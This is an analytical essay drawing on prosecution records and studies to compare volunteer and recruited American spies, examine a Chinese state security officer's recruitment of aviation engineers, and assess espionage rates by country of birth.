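| How they became spies | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
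|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 34 (51%) | 47 (64%) | 39 (59%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 (39%) | 15 (20%) | 16 (24%) |
| Recruited by family or friends | 7 (10%) | 12 (16%) | 11 (17%) |

The table leaves out two people whose route is unknown. Of the remaining 207, foreign services' recruiters found only 57, or 28%. A limit on how many people a service can approach would not have stopped the other 72% from coming forward or bringing in their relatives. But someone still had to receive what they brought, and the amount of work that took varied greatly.

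### Volunteers who needed handlers, and some who didn't

Herbig and Wiskoff (2002), in *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001*, describe a volunteer who required a great deal of work from the KGB. Robert Lee Johnson, an Army sergeant in West Berlin, crossed to East Berlin in 1953 and offered to defect because the Army had passed him over for promotion. The KGB persuaded him to go back to his job and spy. Nine years later he began working at a courier centre outside Paris that handled sealed pouches for American commands across Europe. He took pouches from a triple-locked vault and gave them to the KGB, which copied the documents overnight and resealed the pouches for him to return. The KGB did not have to look for Johnson, but it needed people near Paris every time he brought out a pouch.

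Three of the best-known American spies, John Walker, Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen, were native-born volunteers. Walker, a Navy radioman who worked with codes, spied for the Soviet Union from 1968 to 1985. In the mid-1970s he left the Navy to avoid a new security check, which would have ended his access. He recruited his best friend, Jerry Whitworth, and later his brother and his son. The Soviet Union gained four sources without approaching any of them first. Herbig's table lists Walker as a volunteer and the other three as recruits of family or friends.

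Ames, the CIA officer, went to the KGB in 1985 for $50,000 to pay his debts and eventually received more than $1 million. Hanssen, the FBI agent, also volunteered. He was very cautious and left documents in hidden places, so he needed less handling than a spy who wanted meetings, but he still wanted replies and complained bitterly when his handlers neglected him. "I hate silence," he wrote to them in March 2000. That November he complained that nobody had answered his signal at the hiding place and that he had no regular way to reach them.

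A single handover requires much less work from handlers. William Kampiles, a 23-year-old CIA trainee, resigned in 1977 after a poor evaluation, taking the manual for the KH-11, the most advanced American spy satellite of the time. He sold it to a Soviet military attaché in Greece for $3,000. In 2005 Ariel Weinmann, a sailor who had deserted from his submarine with a laptop full of classified files, walked into the Russian embassy in Vienna and handed over a printed manual. He had hoped for Russian citizenship, a train ticket and a place at a university, but the embassy only promised to be in touch. Russia got the manual without recruiting him, paying him or meeting him again.

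A shortage of handlers would have made it harder to exploit Johnson's access, but it would hardly have mattered for Weinmann's manual. The capacity hypothesis is therefore strongest for secrets an agent must keep supplying over months or years, such as changing naval codes or the contents of each week's pouches, and weak for secrets that someone can carry out once.

### Volunteers failed more often

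Most volunteers were less successful spies than Walker. Unlike the 2017 study, Herbig and Wiskoff's study of 150 spies up to 2001 gives separate results for volunteers and recruits.

| Route | People | Caught before passing anything | Spied for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteered | 94 | 36 (38%) | 13 (14%) |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 32 | 1 (3%) | 13 (41%) |
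| Recruited by family or friends | 22 | 2 (9%) | 5 (23%) |

Volunteers were 64% of these people, but 53% of those who passed any information and 42% of those who spied for at least five years. People recruited by foreign services were only 22% of the total, but also 42% of those who spied for at least five years. Counting every case equally therefore understates the importance of recruitment by foreign services.

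Many of the failures were young servicemen who knew little about espionage. Michael Tobias, a sailor with stolen code cards, telephoned the US Secret Service and tried to sell them back, apparently picking the agency because of its name. A foreign service, by contrast, could choose people with good access and then train them. In 1958, a Soviet recruiter who already knew that Nelson Drummond, a Navy clerk, was in debt stopped him on a London street and offered him £250. The Soviets later gave Drummond a miniature camera, and he spied for about five years.

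However, the gap between 38% and 3% probably exaggerates the advantage of recruitment, because the table includes volunteers' failures but leaves out most of the recruiters'. The database counts a volunteer who telephones the wrong office, since that is attempted espionage, but it has no entry for someone who refuses a foreign officer's approach.

If most spies volunteer, their number should rise and fall with the number of people who have access. The Defense Department had 4.3 million security clearances in 1985 and 2.1 million in 2000. Herbig and Wiskoff know of 45 volunteers who began spying in the 1980s and 13 who began in the 1990s. The number of volunteers fell, as expected, but more steeply than the number of clearances, and the Soviet Union, the main buyer, had collapsed in between. Even if all 45 volunteers in the 1980s held clearances, that is only about one a year for every million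 clearances. The true rate must be higher, since some volunteers escaped detection, but it would have to be a thousand times the detected rate to match the earlier invented example, in which one insider in a thousand volunteered each year.

### Recruits come to light later

Herbig and Wiskoff's figures seemed to support the capacity hypothesis. Foreign services recruited six of the known spies who began in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s, seven in the 1970s and six in the 1980s. The number of volunteers rose from 14 in the 1970s to 45 in the 1980s. Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, had already found a sharp rise in volunteering in the 1980s. Nearly all the recruits worked for the Soviet Union or its allies, and Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that those countries' services had kept up a steady pressure regardless of what was driving the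 volunteers.

Herbig's 2017 study includes 15 people whom foreign services recruited in the 1980s, up from six in her study with Wiskoff fifteen years earlier. The number of volunteers rose only from 45 to 47. Recruits increased more because they made up eight of the nine people on her list who began spying in the 1980s but came to light after Herbig and Wiskoff stopped collecting cases in September 2001. Five of the eight had worked for Cuba and three for China.

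The additions do not rule out a limit on each service's capacity, because Cuba and China had their own officers and could recruit without using Soviet capacity. But a steady six to eight cases a decade is weak evidence of such a limit when late discoveries can more than double one of those counts.

Late discoveries probably also make the volunteers' share of recent cases look too high. Among people who began spying after the Cold War, Herbig and Wiskoff put that share at 70% in 2002. Secrecy News reported two-thirds from Herbig's 2008 update, and by 2017 the figure was 59%. Part of the decline comes from people who started spying after the earlier studies. But if recruits generally stay hidden longer than volunteers, the share may fall further as more recruits are found.

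Two of the late discoveries, Marta Velázquez and Ana Montes, show how one recruitment can lead to another. Cuban intelligence recruited Velázquez in 1983, when she was a graduate student in international studies at Johns Hopkins University. The next year she befriended Montes, a part-time student there, and then assessed and recruited her. In March 1985 the two flew to Madrid, where Cuban agents gave them false passports, and then to Prague, where they received a second set of passports and new clothes for the flight to Cuba. They learned to receive coded radio messages and practised taking polygraph tests.

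Montes became the Defense Intelligence Agency's leading analyst on Cuba and spied until the FBI arrested her in September 2001. Velázquez worked for several government departments and continued to look for possible agents. She moved to Sweden in 2002, and American authorities did not announce the charges against her until 2013.

Velázquez was both an agent and an intermediary who spotted and developed potential recruits among her classmates. This work normally takes up an officer's time, and a Cuban official would have been conspicuous among the students. Cuban intelligence also recruited Kendall Myers, another American connected with the school, and told him to seek a government job with access to secrets. He joined the State Department and spied with his wife Gwendolyn for about 30 years. Like the East Germans who recruited students, Cuba could choose people for their convictions and wait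 for them to gain access to secrets. The radio broadcasts also saved officers' time, because agents could receive instructions without meeting anyone.

### Foreign birth and foreign ties

Naturalised citizens and people with connections abroad make up a larger share of the most recent group.

| Share of known spies | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalised citizens | 22% | 16% | 34% |
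| Had foreign relatives | 53% | 24% | 46% |
| Had foreign business or professional contacts | 18% | 19% | 58% |
| Divided loyalty among their motives | 25% | 24% | 45% |

The figures for relatives and contacts are minimums, because Herbig groups people about whom she has no information with those who had none.

To say whether naturalised citizens spy more often, we would also need their share of the people with access to secrets in each period. Neither Herbig's study nor her earlier one with Wiskoff gives that share. Herbig and Wiskoff instead compare the naturalised share of their spies, 17%, with the naturalised share of the whole American population in 2000, 3.8%. That population includes children and many millions of adults without access. The ratio between the two groups' rates depends heavily on the missing share. If naturalised citizens were 5% of the people with access after 1990,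 Herbig's numbers would mean that they were about ten times as likely as native-born citizens to become known spies. If they were 20%, the ratio would be about two. Later researchers tried to fill this gap by studying rates by country of birth.

Comparing volunteers with recruits partly addresses the problem. Volunteers come forward on their own, while recruits reflect a foreign service's choice of whom to approach as well as people's willingness to spy. In Herbig and Wiskoff's study, 38% of the people recruited by foreign services were naturalised citizens, compared with 12% of the volunteers. Close personal, business or professional ties to foreigners were also more common among these recruits, at 84% compared with 33% of the volunteers.

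This suggests that intelligence services sought out people with foreign ties, or at least found them easier to reach. More than half of the services' recruits began spying outside the United States, where American soldiers and officials often marry or make friends locally. The evidence does not show how many people with such ties turned a recruiter down. In terms of the simple model at the start, the services directed more of their approaches at this group, whose members may or may not have been more likely to agree to each one.

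Loyalty to another country was a common motive among naturalised spies. Among all the spies who began after 1990, divided loyalty was a motive for 17 of the 23 naturalised citizens and 13 of the 44 native-born. Herbig defines divided loyalty broadly, to include political causes such as communism and support for terrorist groups. Kendall Myers, a great-grandson of Alexander Graham Bell, and his wife spied for Cuba without pay because they admired its revolution. Montes said she felt morally obliged to help Cuba defend itself against American policy. Money was the main motive in 37% of cases, slightly more than the 35% for divided loyalty.

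The later cases give little support to the fear that a foreign government will pressure an employee into spying. Coercion was the main motive for five people who began spying before 1980 and for nobody who began after that. In one early case, a foreign intelligence service photographed Irvin Scarbeck, a State Department employee, with a woman and then blackmailed him. Herbig attributes the decline to the fall of the Berlin Wall, which ended communist control over relatives in Eastern Europe, and to greater acceptance of homosexuality. But the Wall fell in November 1989, so its fall cannot explain why coercion was not the main motive for anyone who began in the 1980s. Handlers may have found, as Burkett suggests, that coerced people make poor agents.

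A foreign tie can also matter when the person with the tie has no access to secrets. Tai Shen Kuo came from Taiwan to Louisiana on a tennis scholarship, became an American citizen and imported furniture. A Chinese official encouraged him to get information from friends in government. Kuo paid James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer from his country club, $800 to $1,500 for each paper on Asian military affairs, and Fondren kept supplying papers after he returned to a government job with a Top Secret clearance. Kuo also cultivated Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, with restaurant meals, trips to Las Vegas and the promise of a consulting job. Bergersen thought his information was going to Taiwan. Kuo didn't work at the Pentagon, so it could not have removed him by dismissing its foreign-born employees.

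### Who counts as a spy

Some of the change after 1990 comes from a wider definition of espionage. About 95% of cases in the two earlier groups involved what Herbig calls classic espionage, usually giving a foreign government secret defence information, compared with 78% in the latest group. The rest of the latest group had only broken export controls or acted as unregistered agents of a foreign government, offences that need not involve secrets. John Yai, a naturalised citizen who owned small businesses in Los Angeles, sent North Korea publicly available information. He was not an insider when he was caught, though he hoped to get a government job with access to secrets and to place other young Koreans in such jobs. Some foreign governments also use agents in America to watch immigrant communities. Prosecuting more of these agents probably raises the naturalised share of cases, but that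 increase is not evidence about employees who hold secrets.

The share of spies who had no security clearance when they began also rose, from 18% in the earliest group to 43% among those who started after 1990. Some of those without a clearance relied on an accomplice who had one, and others used secrets they remembered or had kept from an old job. But many had only unclassified material, so it would be wrong to compare them with the number of naturalised citizens who hold clearances, even if that count were complete.

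The latest group also includes people who leaked secrets to journalists or shared them with other Americans. Excluding the seven people whose information went to other Americans would lower the volunteers' share only slightly, from 59% to 56%.

Spies caught in undercover investigations can be hard to classify as volunteers or recruits. In 2012 the FBI wrote to Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submariner, posing as "Vladimir", a Russian offering to pay for technical expertise. Hoffman agreed within hours. Herbig lists him as a recruit for Russia, although no Russian had approached him.

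The early figures may also undercount spies in the CIA. From 1954 until President Ford ended the arrangement in 1976, a secret agreement with the Justice Department let the CIA decide whether to refer its own people for prosecution when it suspected them of a crime. Officials in those years generally preferred to stop a spy quietly, because a trial could reveal secrets and invite retaliation against American agents abroad. Most of the people the government prosecuted for spying between 1950 and 1975 were therefore servicemen or civilians working for the armed forces. A CIA officer recruited by a foreign service in that period could have left the agency without being counted among the 209.

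## A Chinese state security bureau and its approaches to engineers and officials

Chinese intelligence recruited some of the Americans in Herbig's study. Yet for decades many American counterintelligence officials believed that China gathered most of its secrets without recruiting anyone in the usual sense. They illustrated this with a story about spying on a beach. Russian frogmen land from a submarine at night and fill a few buckets with sand, the Americans study the beach by satellite, and China sends a thousand tourists, who each bring home one grain.

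The "thousand grains of sand" theory implies that espionage risk depends only on headcount. Twice as many visitors would bring back twice as much information, and a shortage of handlers would not matter because the visitors don't need any. *A Guide to Chinese Intelligence Operations* (Mattis, 2015) traces the theory to the 1980s, when the FBI noticed many Chinese nationals collecting information without much direction. Chinese officials approached many of them only after they had gone home.

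### The argument over the grains of sand

Peter Mattis, a former CIA counterintelligence analyst, did more than most to discredit the theory, according to Axios' *New book unveils China's formidable spy agencies* (2020). His *Beyond Spy vs. Spy* (2012) breaks it into four claims: that Chinese intelligence concentrates on ethnic Chinese, relies on amateurs, does without ordinary espionage techniques and collects large amounts of low-grade information. He replies that in cases that investigators could link to China's intelligence services, professional officers paid sources who knew that they were dealing with an intelligence service. The beach is also a poor comparison, because anyone can pick up sand on a public beach, while a thousand visitors without access to a weapons laboratory would bring home nothing secret.

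Mattis's rebuttal depends partly on how he defines Chinese intelligence. He leaves out companies, criminals and ambitious employees who act on their own, and he accepts that most of China's collection of foreign science and technology happens outside the intelligence services. Much of this collection is legal, such as cataloguing published research. Some of it is theft with no known intelligence officer behind it, which his cases cannot explain.

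A version of the theory is still current in Washington. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) quotes Bill Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, who testified in 2023 that "non-traditional" collectors carried out a plurality of China's hostile efforts in the United States. He meant engineers, businesspeople, academics and students, many of whom did not realise they were helping Chinese intelligence. But the term covers both students directed by an officer and students acting alone, so we cannot tell from it whether the availability of officers limits the number of collectors.

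The claim about ethnic Chinese sources has more support. In *Chinese Human Intelligence Operations against the United States* (2016), Mattis agrees that many of China's successes involved ethnic Chinese living overseas, but he attributes this to the officers' limitations. Most officers work inside China, have little experience of foreigners and do best with people who visit often and speak their language. If he is right, Chinese intelligence turns to the diaspora because it has too few officers who can approach other foreigners, and better-trained officers would approach a wider range of people.

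### Xu Yanjun's invitations to lecture

The prosecution of Xu Yanjun produced the best public record of how one Chinese officer spent his time. Xu joined the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian intelligence agency, in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in the Sixth Bureau of its branch in Jiangsu, the province around Nanjing. His job there was to obtain foreign aviation technology.

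The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (2024) describes Xu's method. From 2013, he and his colleagues invited experts from foreign aviation companies to lecture in China, covered their travel and paid them afterwards. Xu usually posed as "Qu Hui", a director of a provincial science association. Specialists from state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics met Xu beforehand to learn what technology he wanted. They then talked to the visitor, judged the value of what they heard and suggested follow-up questions.

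As an intermediary, the university gave Xu a believable reason to write to strangers, a place to meet them and people who could understand the answers. Visitors could also give away information without becoming agents. James Gaylord, a retired FBI agent who had interviewed many scientists of Chinese origin after such trips, told The New York Times for *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023) that students would crowd round a lecturer and keep asking for more sensitive details until some lecturers gave way. MSS officers sometimes took information without the visitors' cooperation. Some officers took the guests to dinner while others hacked or copied the computers left in their hotel rooms, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*.

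The lectures are the strongest evidence in Xu's case for the headcount hypothesis. A bureau that can collect something from nearly every visitor will collect more as more engineers accept invitations, and academics can do much of the work. Xu had to spend far more of his own time to get material regularly from someone inside a company, as his dealings with GE Aviation show.

### The engineer from GE Aviation

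In March 2017 David Zheng, who had moved from China to the United States in 2003, received a LinkedIn message from Chen Feng, an official at the Nanjing university. Zheng worked on the lightweight composite cases that surround an engine's fan blades. He felt honoured by the invitation to speak, and the trip would let him attend a nephew's wedding and a college reunion. He warned Chen that he could not share GE's proprietary information. But he did not tell GE about the lecture, and he downloaded five of its export-controlled training files before leaving.

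Chen introduced Zheng to "Qu Hui" in Nanjing and gave him $3,500 after the talk. The New York Times reports that Zheng refused to answer a student's question about GE's design but forgot to delete his slides from the university's computer. Some of the slides had pictures with GE's logo. He emailed a student asking for the slides to be deleted and thought the matter was over.

The FBI interviewed Zheng on 1 November 2017. He first claimed that he had seen only friends and family, then gradually admitted the visit. Bradley Hull, the agent in charge of the case, said in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026) that the interview lasted nearly eight hours. Zheng agreed to help the FBI in return for a promise not to prosecute him.

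From then on, the FBI controlled what Xu received. Agents first had Zheng offer to lecture again around the Chinese New Year, when they knew the university would be closed, so that Chen would pass him to Xu. GE removed anything useful from a design document, and Zheng sent it to Xu. Xu replied with a list of further requirements and asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work laptop. Later he told Zheng to bring the laptop to Europe. According to Hull, the MSS planned to take it in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris.

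The FBI wanted Xu in Belgium, which had agreed to arrest him. When Zheng said he could meet only in Brussels, Xu was furious, because his superiors had approved travel to the Netherlands and France but not Belgium. He went anyway, with a colleague. Belgian police arrested both men on 1 April 2018 near the café where Xu expected to meet Zheng. Xu was carrying $7,000 and blank memory cards.

Xu, Chen and several others had worked on Zheng for more than a year, and for the last five months the FBI had been writing Zheng's side of the conversation. An officer in Nanjing could easily contact an engineer, but collecting a laptop outside China required official permission and a second officer, and both officers risked prison.

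### How many people delivered

The appeals court names five people whom Xu's group approached for their knowledge. It also names Frederic Hascoet, a manager at the French engine maker Safran, whom Xu targeted differently.

| Person approached | Employer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur Gau | Honeywell | Sent controlled technical data; pleaded guilty in 2021 |
| David Zheng | GE Aviation | Gave one lecture, then worked for the FBI |
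| Bin Liang | Fokker | Agreed to come to China and share information |
| "Sun Li", an alias | Boeing | Met Xu, then broke off contact |
| Linda Li | Several aviation companies | Unclear |

On a strict count, one of the five delivered what Xu wanted, or three if Zheng's lecture and Liang's agreement to share information are included. The Safran operation adds at least one more person who carried out Xu's instructions. Xu had recruited insiders at the company's plant in China, and in 2013 he told one to put malware on Hascoet's computer, hoping to reach the company's network in France. These insiders worked where Xu could meet them safely, so Safran could not have kept them out by changing whom it hired in France.

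Xu drew Gau in gradually. According to a Bloomberg account published by the Greek news site Proto Thema, Gau tried to return $3,000 in cash after his first lecture, but Xu insisted he keep it. The next year, Gau emailed slides containing design data for Honeywell's auxiliary power units before giving a private talk in a hotel room. He told a judge, "Because of the payment, I felt obligated."

Xu also used family ties, but to do favours. Liang's parents had lost their home in China to a development project, and Liang accepted the invitation after Xu arranged to help them. Xu told the Boeing specialist that he had been in touch with the specialist's father, an academic in China. The specialist ended contact after realising that Xu wanted something other than advice on project management. Relatives in China gave Xu a way to start a conversation with both people, and one agreed to cooperate.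 Two cases are too few to show how much such ties raise the rate of agreement, but they suggest that looking only for threats would miss part of the effect.

The five are not a random sample, because prosecutors chose cases that would persuade a jury. Hull told SpyCast that investigators found more than 2,000 contacts on Xu's devices, including people at most Western aviation companies. He called the contacts "a real mix", which included people Xu knew in China's own aviation industry. If one in fifty had been an agent, Xu's group would have been running more than 40 people, several times as many as a wartime Soviet handler in America. Hull would not say how many investigations the contacts led to, but he did say that the authorities convicted several engineers and software developers.

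Conviction counts would also miss much of Xu's work. Of the five people in the table, only Gau is known to have been convicted in the case. Zheng's agreement spared him a charge but barred him from aviation for life. Hull added that many companies dismiss an employee when the FBI raises a concern, which ends any chance of learning what the person passed on.

A jury convicted Xu of all four charges in November 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in November 2022. The judge estimated that Xu intended to cause GE a loss of about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1% of GE's commercial engine business for one year. GE had told Hull that the information on one engineer's laptop had cost an estimated $1.42 billion to produce. Even on the judge's cautious assumptions, one successful recruitment could have justified years of lectures that produced no recruits.

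### Ji Chaoqun's background checks

Xu also handled Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese citizen who arrived in Chicago in August 2013 to study electrical engineering. Ji had met Xu's superior at a recruitment fair while he was a student in China. *United States of America v. Ji Chaoqun* (McKay, 2018), an FBI affidavit, describes how a second officer took Ji to dinner in Beijing and told him spy stories. Xu then met Ji in Nanjing, at first pretending to be a professor. Three officers spent time on one student who had no access to anything secret.

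The Jiangsu branch formally registered Ji as an overseas agent in January 2014. His best-documented task came in August 2015, when he bought background reports on eight people from American websites and emailed them to Xu under the title "Midterm test questions". The companies sold these reports to the public, but only to customers in the United States. Ji told an undercover agent that his contacts had found it inconvenient to pay from China.

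All eight were naturalised American citizens born in China or Taiwan. At least seven worked for, or had recently retired from, defence contractors cleared to handle secrets. A contractor that counted its foreign nationals would have missed all of them. Xu's group selected people by origin, but it was looking for people with access, many of whom had become citizens.

The list also covered only a tiny fraction of the Chinese-born scientists and engineers in the United States, even with the nine or more names that the Justice Department says Xu gave Ji. That fits the capacity hypothesis, though other agents may have been checking other names. Neither McKay nor the Justice Department reports that anyone on the list agreed to spy.

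Ji tried to gain access of his own. In May 2016 he joined the US Army Reserve through a programme for foreigners with useful skills, which offered a quick route to citizenship. He hoped to get a top-secret clearance, and he denied any contact with a foreign government on his application. He later told an undercover FBI agent that his military identity card would get him onto bases, and he offered to photograph aircraft carriers. As far as the public record shows, his handlers had received little from him beyond the background reports when the FBI charged him in September 2018, nearly five years after he became an agent.

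In 2022 a jury convicted Ji of acting as an unregistered agent, conspiring to do so and lying to the Army, but acquitted him of two counts of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department. He received eight years in prison (Justice Department, *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years in Prison*). He lost an appeal in July 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *Chinese Spy Can’t Shake Criminal Conviction, Eight-Year Sentence*, 2024), and Xu lost his the following month.

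President Biden granted Xu and Ji clemency on 22 November 2024, before either had finished his sentence, as part of an exchange for three Americans imprisoned in China (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*). Tucker, Madhani and Lee (2024), in *China releases 3 Americans imprisoned for years as US returns 4 people*, reported the exchange on 28 November. ABC7 Chicago found a court filing that confirmed Ji's release. Xu had spent about six and a half years in custody.

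### Running agents from inside China

Xu usually met people in China, which was typical. Mattis examined three Americans who spied or tried to, and found that Chinese officers had handled all of them from within China. Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a translator for the US government, spied for almost 40 years. When he had documents to deliver, he posted a letter to an address in Hong Kong and later met a courier in Canada. Tai Shen Kuo, the furniture importer who cultivated two Pentagon employees, met his Chinese officers only in China. Glenn Duffie Shriver was a recent American graduate living in China when he entered an essay contest on US–China relations that Chinese intelligence had set up to find recruits. He accepted $70,000 and applied twice to the State Department and once to the CIA, but neither hired him.

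Expelling diplomats does little to disrupt this arrangement because most of the handlers are in China. The arrangement also makes Chinese intelligence depend on targets who travel. Someone who studied in China or returns every year to see relatives is easier to cultivate than a colleague of the same nationality who never goes. Shriver had no Chinese ancestry, so time spent in China may sometimes matter more than where a person was born.

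Published evidence on how many agents a Chinese officer can manage is mixed. In 2016 Mattis wrote that both the civilian and the military services seemed to use more than one officer for each source. But in 2012 he had written that four agents "revolved around a single Chinese intelligence officer, and possibly a second". They were Kuo, the two Pentagon employees and Chi Mak, an engineer at a California defence contractor. These observations are compatible because Kuo recruited the Pentagon employees and collected their information himself, much as Golos did with his sources in wartime America.

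Chinese officers may also have become quicker at recruiting sources. Many analysts believed that they spent years developing a source and might never ask outright. Mattis concluded from his interviews that they were willing to offer money within the first three meetings. Faster recruitment lets each officer try more people, although more of them will probably refuse or report the approach.

### Recruitment through LinkedIn

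Finding people to approach has become much easier. Mattis warned that China had gained a directory of possible targets by acquiring US government personnel files on millions of people with security clearances. LinkedIn is a less complete directory, but anyone can search it and use it to send messages.

One successful approach began in February 2017, when Kevin Mallory answered a LinkedIn message from a supposed recruiter, who put him in touch with a man claiming to work for a Shanghai think tank. Mallory was an American citizen and former CIA officer who spoke Mandarin and was short of money. He flew to Shanghai twice that spring and received $25,000 and a phone set up for secret messages. He had left government years earlier, so he offered classified documents he had kept. US customs officers found undeclared cash in his luggage after the second trip. A jury convicted him in 2018, and a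 judge sentenced him to 20 years in 2019.

LinkedIn took the place of a chance meeting at a conference or an embassy reception, but the Chinese officers still had to meet Mallory, pay him and teach him to communicate secretly. He was arrested within five months of the first message.

The published totals count first contacts. Germany's domestic intelligence agency said in December 2017 that Chinese intelligence had used fake LinkedIn profiles to contact more than 10,000 Germans. In October 2023 the head of MI5 said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. Neither figure measures how many people replied or gave anything away. If 1% of the British group had become agents, China would have had 200 agents to run, which would occupy about 30 handlers at six or seven agents each. The warnings that MI5 and its allies gave in 2025 and 2026 were also about approaches,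 so they are not evidence that the number of agents has grown as fast as the number of approaches.

AI tools are beginning to affect this early stage. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning ChatGPT accounts, apparently operated from China, whose users had posed as journalists and analysts and used the chatbot to write and translate messages. This is evidence that AI makes it easier to contact people, but it doesn't show that anyone was recruited. Xu and Mallory's handlers worked before chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, so their cases cannot show how much of the later stages AI could take over. SCSP's prediction that one system could develop hundreds of people at once is still unproven.

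The operation against Xu suggests that persuading someone by text can be partly mechanical. The FBI gave Zheng a long script in English and Mandarin, with a different response for each reply Xu might make. The FBI had learned from Xu's diary that he hated his boss, so it gave Zheng a difficult boss to complain about, and Xu trusted him for months. AI could let recruiters produce such scripts with little effort, but it would do the same for counterintelligence. An officer in Nanjing would then have more reason to doubt that a helpful engineer was real. More contacts could therefore mean more checking for each agent, which would use up some of the time saved.

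### How large is the ministry?

China does not publish the size of the MSS's staff. Published estimates run from about 110,000 to about 600,000, though the higher figure may include people in other Chinese security agencies. Even by the lowest estimate, the ministry is many times larger than East Germany's HVA ever was.

The ministry's total staff is a poor guide to its number of handlers, because most of its work is not foreign espionage. It does work that the United States divides between the CIA and the FBI, and it has a central headquarters, provincial departments and many municipal bureaus. Mattis writes that the departments and bureaus spend most of their effort watching for threats within their own areas, and that only a few provincial departments routinely collect intelligence on the United States.

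The number of people the ministry could run as foreign agents depends heavily on what share of its employees handle them. If the ministry has 110,000 employees and 1% of them handle agents abroad, its 1,100 handlers could run about 7,000 people at the wartime Soviet rate. If the share is 0.1%, its 110 handlers could run about 700. Public information doesn't establish which share is closer to the real one.

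Weak training reduces the number further. In 2016 Mattis found little sign of a central training programme for new officers, and thought the quality of recruits varied with the local universities that supplied them. Political purges under Mao had also removed many of the people who knew how to recruit foreigners. The ministry has had years to improve since 2016, but hiring officers is far easier than producing ones a foreign engineer would trust.

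## What prosecution records say about foreign birth and espionage

Foreign-born people make up a larger share of known spies than of the population, as we would expect if they spy more often than natives. Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, counted 1,485 people who committed espionage or a related crime on American soil between 1990 and 2019. Of these, 890 were foreign-born, 583 native-born Americans and 12 of unknown origin.

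| Birthplace | All cases | Annual rate | Ratio to native-born | Without arms-export cases | Annual rate | Ratio to native-born |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 1 | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million | 1 |
| Any foreign country | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 5.8 | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million | 4.8 |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 32 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 | 42 |

In a given year, a foreign-born person was about six times as likely as a native-born American to become a known spy, and a person born in China was about 32 times as likely. Even for people born in China, the rate was only 1 in 404,000 a year, so an employer with 1,000 Chinese-born workers would expect one known spy in about 400 years. A company with valuable secrets probably faces a much higher risk, because these rates cover the whole population and most people have no access to anything worth stealing.

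### Arms smugglers and tourists

More than half of the 1,485 people (815) broke the Arms Export Control Act, which requires a permit to export weapons, ammunition and some technical information about them. Of these, 281 supplied buyers in Mexico, probably drug cartels and other criminals, and 170 of the 281 were born in Mexico. Nowrasteh wrote on the Cato Institute's website that many of the arms exporters were probably not spies, but that he had kept them all in the count to avoid accusations of cherry-picking. A few clearly belong there, such as John Reece Roth, a native-born professor at the University of Tennessee who exported data on plasma technology for drones that he had developed under an Air Force contract.

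Leaving out the arms cases lowers the ratio for all foreign-born people from 5.8 to 4.8 but raises the ratio for people born in China from 32 to 42. The Chinese-born ratio rises because the exclusion removes half of the native-born spies but only a third of the Chinese-born ones.

The population figures are a bigger problem. Nowrasteh added the number of temporary visitors who arrived each year to the number of foreign-born residents, so a tourist who stayed for a week counts as much as an engineer who stayed all year. His rates imply an average of about 66 million foreign-born people a year, far more than have ever lived in the country at one time. Including tourists makes foreign-born workers look less likely to spy than they are, and including native-born children, pensioners and shop assistants has the same effect for native-born engineers.

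As with the naturalised citizens in Herbig's study, a fair ratio depends on how many people in each group had access to secrets. If, for example, the average Chinese-born person in the data were five times as likely as the average native-born American to have a job with valuable secrets, the ratio of 42 would fall to about eight.

### Similar numbers of people, different numbers of spies

Multiplying each country's number of spies by its annual rate gives the population Nowrasteh used, which makes it possible to compare countries that sent similar numbers of people.

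| Country of birth | People present, summed over 30 years | Known spies, without arms-export cases | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 74 million | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |
| India | 71 million | 14 | 1 in 5.1 million |
| South Korea | 36 million | 9 | 1 in 4.0 million |
| Taiwan | 21 million | 27 | 1 in 785,000 |
| Russia | 17 million | 19 | 1 in 919,000 |
| Iran | 10 million | 60 | 1 in 168,000 |

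China and India had almost the same number of people in the United States, and both sent many engineers and science students, but nearly nine times as many known spies came from China as from India. Mexico's total was about 550 million, more than seven times China's, but at most two of the known spies were born in Mexico when arms cases are excluded. An employer who grouped Chinese, Indian and Mexican staff together as "foreign" would predict espionage very badly.

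Some of the differences come from American law and diplomacy. Many of the Iranians had broken the American trade embargo on Iran, which an exporter can do without access to secrets. Nowrasteh also notes that prosecutors rarely charged people who spied for Israel in the mid-1990s, although the government claimed there were many. Spies from friendly countries may therefore be missing from the data.

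The contrast between China and India fits the capacity hypothesis, but many of the offenders had no handler. Nowrasteh (2021), in *How Much of a Threat is Espionage from Chinese Immigrants?*, reports that two-thirds of the Chinese-born offenders took commercial secrets, which rarely involved national security. One couple, for example, conspired to steal research on childhood cancer.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) describes a typical case. David Lee, a technical director at the paint company Valspar, downloaded its trade secrets after accepting a job as a vice-president in the Shanghai office of a Japanese competitor. The authorities arrested him before he could deliver them. The size of a foreign intelligence service's staff does not limit thefts like this, because the thief, like a volunteer spy, finds the buyer himself.

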